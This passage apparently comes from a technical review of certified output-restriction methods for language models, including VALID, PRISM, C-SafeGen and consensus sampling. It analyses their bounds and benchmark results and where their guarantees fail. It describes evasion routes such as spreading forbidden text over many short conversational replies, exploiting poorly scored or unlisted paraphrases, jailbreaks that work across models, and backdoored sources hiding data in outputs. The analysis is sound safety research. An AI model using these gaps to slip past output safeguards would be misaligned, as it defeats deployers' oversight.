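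Most of the forbidden test answers came from the same sources as PRISM's training examples, so a more informative test used conversations that were not in any guide's training data. On a sample from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with 25 chatbots, VALID wrongly rejected more than half of the medical answers whenever ε was below 1. Only PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC gave a meaningful bound with fewer than 20 percent false rejections, and only PRISM-BC did so with fewer than 5 percent.

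Zhang and colleagues also tested forbidden answers that resemble medical ones. In one test, they reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a Llama model write convincing explanations for the false claims. They measured performance by the chance that a guide ranks a random true answer above a random false one. VALID scored 80 percent, the unadapted Llama guide 84 percent and PRISM-BC 92 percent. General knowledge evidently helps on this test, though its forbidden answers are false rather than off-topic.

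Another test used maths problems set in medical stories, such as dosage calculations. VALID rejected 86 percent of the 100 maths answers but also 17 percent of the real medical answers, and it gave no meaningful bound at false rejection rates below 30 percent. PRISM-BC made no errors. However, many deployers of a medical chatbot would put dosage calculations in the T-set, so rejecting them may not be the right behaviour.

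PRISM-BC's results also have a possible confounder, because the classifier may have learned partly to recognize chatbot prose. Its permitted training examples came from PubMedQA, whose answers come from research papers, while chatbots wrote about two-thirds of the forbidden examples. Recognizing chatbot prose would help it on both of these tests, where a Llama model wrote the false explanations and the maths stories. It would also explain why its false rejections rose from 0.1 to 8.6 percent when L wrote the medical answers.

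### Why the two papers disagree about VALID

Emde and colleagues report 66.7 and 47.7 percent for VALID on certified PubMedQA, while Zhang and colleagues report 31.8 and 0.4 percent. The main model's uncertified scores in the two papers are within a point of each other, so most of the difference must come from the acceptance test.

The most likely cause is the test forbidden set. Emde and colleagues computed ε on cleaned SQuAD answers. Zhang and colleagues do not say which set they used to set ε in their benchmark, but their general test set mixes SQuAD with ShareGPT and Magpie. They removed SQuAD answers shorter than ten tokens but do not mention a minimum length for the other two datasets. They also acknowledge that some medical conversations may remain in Magpie. One short or partly medical answer in the set is enough to force a lower k for every response.

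The steep fall from 31.8 to 0.4 percent suggests that the answer setting the limit is short. Tightening ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ means lowering k × N by 16.6 for that answer. If it has 100 tokens, k falls by less than 0.2, which should hardly affect the other answers. If it has three tokens, k falls by 5.5, and almost every medical answer would fail.

The guides may also differ. Emde and colleagues released two for medicine, one trained on reference answers and one trained further on answers from Llama-3-8B, but Zhang and colleagues mention only "the publicly released checkpoint". Zhang and colleagues also say in one place that the Instruct version of Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, which would change L's probabilities. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a score near zero, because the retested guide still separated medical from forbidden answers fairly well.

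Both sets of figures can therefore be correct. A domain certificate measured on tidy Wikipedia answers is weak evidence of the ε the same system would have on real chat, and the LMSYS-Chat result suggests that VALID's original guide is not good enough for real chat.

### What the classifier's score means in the bound

The theorem holds for any non-negative score that does not depend on the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they turn PRISM-BC's score into G(y). The raw score s(y) can be negative, which would leave the logarithm in VALID's test undefined. Using σ(s(y)) would avoid this, but it would have to be extremely small to produce PRISM-BC's median constriction, whose logarithm is about 3,200.

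One consistent reading is that s(y) replaces the guide's average log-probability per token, so that G(y) = 2^(N × s(y)). The bound would then be valid, and long answers with clearly negative scores would get extremely low limits. But a forbidden answer misclassified as medical could get a limit far above 1, which would offer no protection.

The reported thresholds make the scale harder to interpret. PRISM-BC used k = −1.1 for ordinary maths questions and k = 12.8 for those in medical stories, so k was apparently chosen separately for each test. For a 100-token answer, that change alone multiplies the limit by about 10⁴¹⁸. To rely on the 72.4 percent at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, a reader would need the exact formula for G(y), the threshold and the forbidden set used to obtain it.

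## What does the guarantee leave uncovered in a deployed system?

Adding up VALID's limits on single responses bounds the chance that the chatbot gives any forbidden response. At realistic settings, this bound is usually far above 1.

### From one response to all of them

For forbidden responses of exactly N tokens, the factor 2^(kN) × T is the same for each response, so it comes out of the sum:

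total limit = 2^(kN) × T × G(F_N),

where G(F_N) is the guide's total probability for all forbidden responses of that length. Take k = 5.35, the threshold that best separated medical answers from others, with one try and 30 tokens. A calculation from the theorem then gives a factor of 2^160.5, or about 2 × 10⁴⁸. The sum is below 1 only if G gives the whole forbidden set a probability below about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Even if G wrote a forbidden text of that length only once in a trillion attempts, the total limit would be about 2 × 10³⁶.

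The limits on individual forbidden responses can all be tiny and still add up to a large total. Suppose G gives each token of a forbidden response a probability of 0.001. For a 30-token response, G(y) is 10⁻⁹⁰ and the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁴². If some prompt led L to spread its probability evenly over 10⁴² of these responses, each one would pass the test and the system would go off topic every time. A total limit above 1 doesn't show that the system often goes off topic, though. L's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so L could never reach the limit for every response at once.

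Real models concentrate their probability more than this, but measurements by Emde and colleagues show a milder version of the problem. At one setting, at least a tenth of L's answers to non-medical questions passed the test, so the system's total chance of answering those questions off topic was roughly 10 percent or more, even though the theorem applied to each answer.

The cause is that VALID's threshold grows with length, which makes the factor in the total limit grow exponentially. With a fixed threshold of c bits, the total limit would be 2^c × T × G(F), which could be small for a good guide.

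### What a limit of 10⁻⁹ means over a year

Emde and colleagues recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for an example system that handles 10 requests a second and whose deployer can tolerate a response from the test forbidden set about once a year.

Ten requests a second add up to about 3.15 × 10⁸ a year. With ε = 10⁻⁹, one particular response should appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, even if every request is an attack. For 1,000 responses with this limit each, the combined limit is about 315 appearances a year. Limiting the whole set to one appearance a year would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹². The recommendation is therefore right for a single response but not for a large set.

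For a finite test set, the deployer can get a tighter bound by adding up the atomic limits of the set's members instead of multiplying the largest limit by the number of members. Most of the limits are far below the largest, so the sum may not be much greater than ε.

The example also assumes a tighter bound than the medical system achieved at a moderate rate of wrong rejections. At ε = 10⁻⁵, that system wrongly rejected 15 percent of the reference answers, and the same traffic would allow a given forbidden response to appear up to about 3,150 times a year.

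### Responses that are not on the list

A certificate computed on a test forbidden set implies nothing, by itself, about any other response. The theorem allows G to be replaced with any non-negative score that ignores the prompt. If G were replaced with a score of 0 for every response on the list and 1 for everything else, each listed response would get a limit of 0, and the domain certificate on the list would be perfect. Every other response would pass because L(y|x) can't exceed 1, even a copy of a listed tax-fraud plan with one comma moved.

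This blocklist would also keep L's full 73.4 percent on the certified PubMedQA benchmark at any ε, as long as no medical answer is on the list. Requiring G to be a real probability distribution wouldn't solve the problem either, since one could remove the listed responses from any language model's distribution and rescale the remaining probabilities.

The theorem doesn't show that VALID's guide will give low scores to off-topic responses outside the test forbidden set. That is an empirical claim about how well the guide generalizes, though a reasonable one. The guide never saw the test forbidden set in training, and it gives those responses low scores because they look unlike medical text. Other off-topic responses should look unlike medical text too.

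The evidence for VALID is good on typical responses but poor on the worst-scored ones. Zhang and colleagues tested guides on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that was in no guide's training data. VALID's guide distinguished a random off-topic response from a random medical one 99.3 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the time on LMSYS-Chat. Yet the same guide gave no useful domain certificate on LMSYS-Chat, because a few badly scored responses, which are the ones an attacker will look for, are enough to ruin a certificate.

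Random sampling could support a weaker claim. If the test set were 1,000 independent draws from some source of forbidden text, we could be 99 percent confident that no more than about 0.5 percent of that source's output has a limit above the largest one in the test set. That 0.5 percent may still include an enormous number of responses, and attackers can use other sources.

The deployer also cannot always replace the list with an exact rule. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output is forbidden. No such algorithm exists for idealized rules about whether a statement is true or what a piece of code does when it runs.

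The proof doesn't show that errors are common or contradict VALID's theorem, which doesn't guarantee perfect sorting. For a ban that depends on meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. A domain certificate covers any attacker who can choose the prompt, but it doesn't give an error rate for the forbidden set as a whole.

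### Answers without their questions

Because G is not given the prompt, it gives a response the same score whatever the user asked. Emde and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer if a user asks how often a tax report is due, but it is off topic and terrible advice if the user asks how often to shower.

Both the algorithm and the definition of the forbidden set F have this limitation. F contains responses, not pairs of questions and responses, so "Once a year" is forbidden either for every question or for none. The same is true of "yes", "twice a day" and any other short answer whose meaning depends on the question.

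Emde and colleagues suggest fine-tuning L to give explicit answers, such as one that repeats the word "shower", so that the answers contain something G can recognize. This should help with ordinary users, but under attack it works only if L still answers explicitly, and the certificate was meant to avoid depending on how L behaves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM has the same weakness and leave prompt-aware certification to future work.

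### On-topic answers that are wrong

Emde and colleagues also expect that a small guide often can't distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings, although PRISM's best guide was better at this. A false medical answer may therefore pass as easily as a true one. They describe VALID as suited to "shushing" a model, not to aligning it. Its guarantee doesn't cover harmful answers that stay on topic, such as a health chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous dose.

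Emde and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might steer L towards wording that G scores highly. The resulting response could have a looser limit, but the attack could not exceed that limit.

The last drawback the paper lists is computation, which includes running G on every candidate. This takes little compute in the medical setup, where G has about 2 percent as many parameters as L. In the PRISM setup, G has about an eighth as many as L. Users also wait longer to see a response. Most chatbots show words as they generate them, but this system can't because the test needs the complete response.

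### The probabilities have to be exact

Besides temperature, the acceptance test has to take into account top-k and top-p, settings that deployers often use to exclude unlikely tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The medical experiments used a temperature of 1 and no such cut-off.

Suppose a deployer adds a cut-off but leaves the test unchanged. If the remaining tokens hold 90 percent of the probability at each step, the system draws each of them about 1.11 times as often as the probabilities in the test indicate. The error grows to a factor of 24 over 30 tokens and about 38,000 over 100. Computing L(y|x) from the rescaled probabilities removes the error.

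A deployer who runs an open model can do this. A deployer who pays to use a model on another company's servers needs the company to return the exact probability of every token, which many hosted models don't provide. *Lumos* treats models as black boxes partly because outsiders can't access the parameters of proprietary frontier models. VALID doesn't need L's parameters, but it does need the token probabilities as well as the text of the answer.

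### Repeated requests and conversations

Over q requests, the chance of getting a particular response at least once is at most q times its limit for a single request, even if the attacker adapts each prompt to earlier results. The factor of q hardly matters when that limit is 10⁻⁴⁰, but it can matter for short responses.

In a conversation, the system can treat everything written so far as the prompt x. The theorem then applies to each new reply, but not to the replies taken together. In the earlier example, G gives each out-of-domain token a probability of 0.01 and k is 2. With one try, a forbidden text of 30 tokens has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴². If the same text is spread over ten replies of three tokens, the limit for each reply is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. A user could repeat each request until it worked, and after about 160,000 requests in total, the limits would no longer rule out success.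 The example system handles that many in under five hours. The fragments also might not count as forbidden on their own.

Some certificates cover whole conversations. *Lumos* can express a limit on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer at any point in a conversation. The limit holds for conversations drawn at random from a specified graph of related questions, so it doesn't cover a user who chooses each question freely.

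### Models that reason before they answer

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before the visible answer. Nobody can then compute the probability of the answer given only the prompt, because it is an average over every chain of reasoning the model might have written, but the proof doesn't need that probability.

Let r be the reasoning that L has sampled. The system can run the same test with L(y|x, r), the probability of the answer given the prompt and that reasoning. It accepts y only if

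L(y|x, r) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where N counts the tokens of the visible answer. On one try, the chance of releasing y is the sum, over all chains r that lead to acceptance, of L(r|x) × L(y|x, r). Each L(y|x, r) in that sum is at or below the ceiling, and the probabilities L(r|x) add up to at most 1. The sum is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and T tries multiply it by at most T. This is the original bound.

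The adapted proof covers only the visible answer. No certificate limits what the reasoning contains, even if the system displays it, stores it where others can read it, or uses it to operate other software.

Good answers may also become harder to release. If the reasoning ends with a draft of the answer, L may give the final version a probability close to 1. The test then accepts the answer only if the limit is also close to 1, and a useful guide rarely sets the limit that high for a long answer.

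### Guarantees with a different scope

Unlike VALID, some methods limit harmful responses as a group. One is the sampling bound that Nazeri and colleagues compute for a single prompt. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a system that checks a response piece by piece while the model writes it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes combining several models and releasing only responses on which enough of them agree.

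| Guarantee | Prompts it covers | What it limits | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | Every prompt, with one limit for all | Each response separately | Proof |
| Sampling bound | One fixed prompt | All responses that a judge calls harmful | At a chosen confidence |
| C-SafeGen | Prompts like those in the calibration data | The average risk score from a guardrail model | At a chosen confidence |
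| Consensus sampling | Every prompt, with a limit that depends on the prompt | Any set of unsafe responses, as a total | Proof, relative to the safest models |

The sampling bound needs no list of forbidden texts because a classifier or a human moderator judges each response, so every harmful paraphrase counts. But the bound is imprecise. Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct how to rob a bank, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limits on the chance of a harmful answer were between 9 and 12 percent. Their search through the tree of possible responses gave lower limits that are certain, but the highest was about one in a million, so the true chance could lie anywhere between the lower and upper limits.

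C-SafeGen covers many prompts at once. After each complete claim, a guardrail model estimates how likely the text so far is to be safe, and if the estimate is too low, the system generates the claim again. Kang and colleagues then measure the average risk on calibration prompts and compute an upper limit that holds with high probability. In experiments that included adversarial strings, every configuration certified for a risk of 10 percent stayed below that level.

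The guardrail takes the prompt as input, so it could in principle flag "Once a year" as an answer about showering. But risk in the guarantee is measured by the guardrail's score, so a harmful response that the guardrail scores as safe adds almost nothing to the measured risk. A new kind of attack may also be unlike anything in the calibration data.

Consensus sampling is the closest relative of VALID, and also builds on the copyright method by Vyas and colleagues. On each try, the algorithm picks one of the models at random and lets it write a response y. It then computes the probability of y under every model. If the deployer assumes that at least s of the models are safe, the algorithm accepts y with probability

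(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities).

The algorithm abstains after R failed tries. For each prompt, the total chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, if s is 2, the two safest models have risks of one and three in a million, and R is 10, the limit is 20 in a million.

This total stays useful because the chance of releasing y on one try equals the average of its s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. The sum over all unsafe responses is therefore at most those models' average risk. The total multiplies this risk only by R, which, unlike 2^(kN), doesn't grow with length.

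However, the models receive the prompt, so a jailbreak that works on all of them raises their risk, and therefore the limit. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work across many models, and they consider the method better suited to countering backdoors, which someone would have to plant in several models. The risk also accumulates over repeated requests, as it does with VALID.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a compromised picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one try to zero with four. The hidden message was easy to catch in this setup because the bad source gave its own pictures a probability of 1.

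A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to use failed attempts to identify and exclude unsafe models. It assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones.

Long text is harder, because even two safe models may rarely give the same wording a similar probability. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap by summing the lower of the two models' probabilities over all responses. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the system abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, or about 12 percent for R = 20. For ordinary language models, the overlap can shrink exponentially with response length, so the system might almost never answer.
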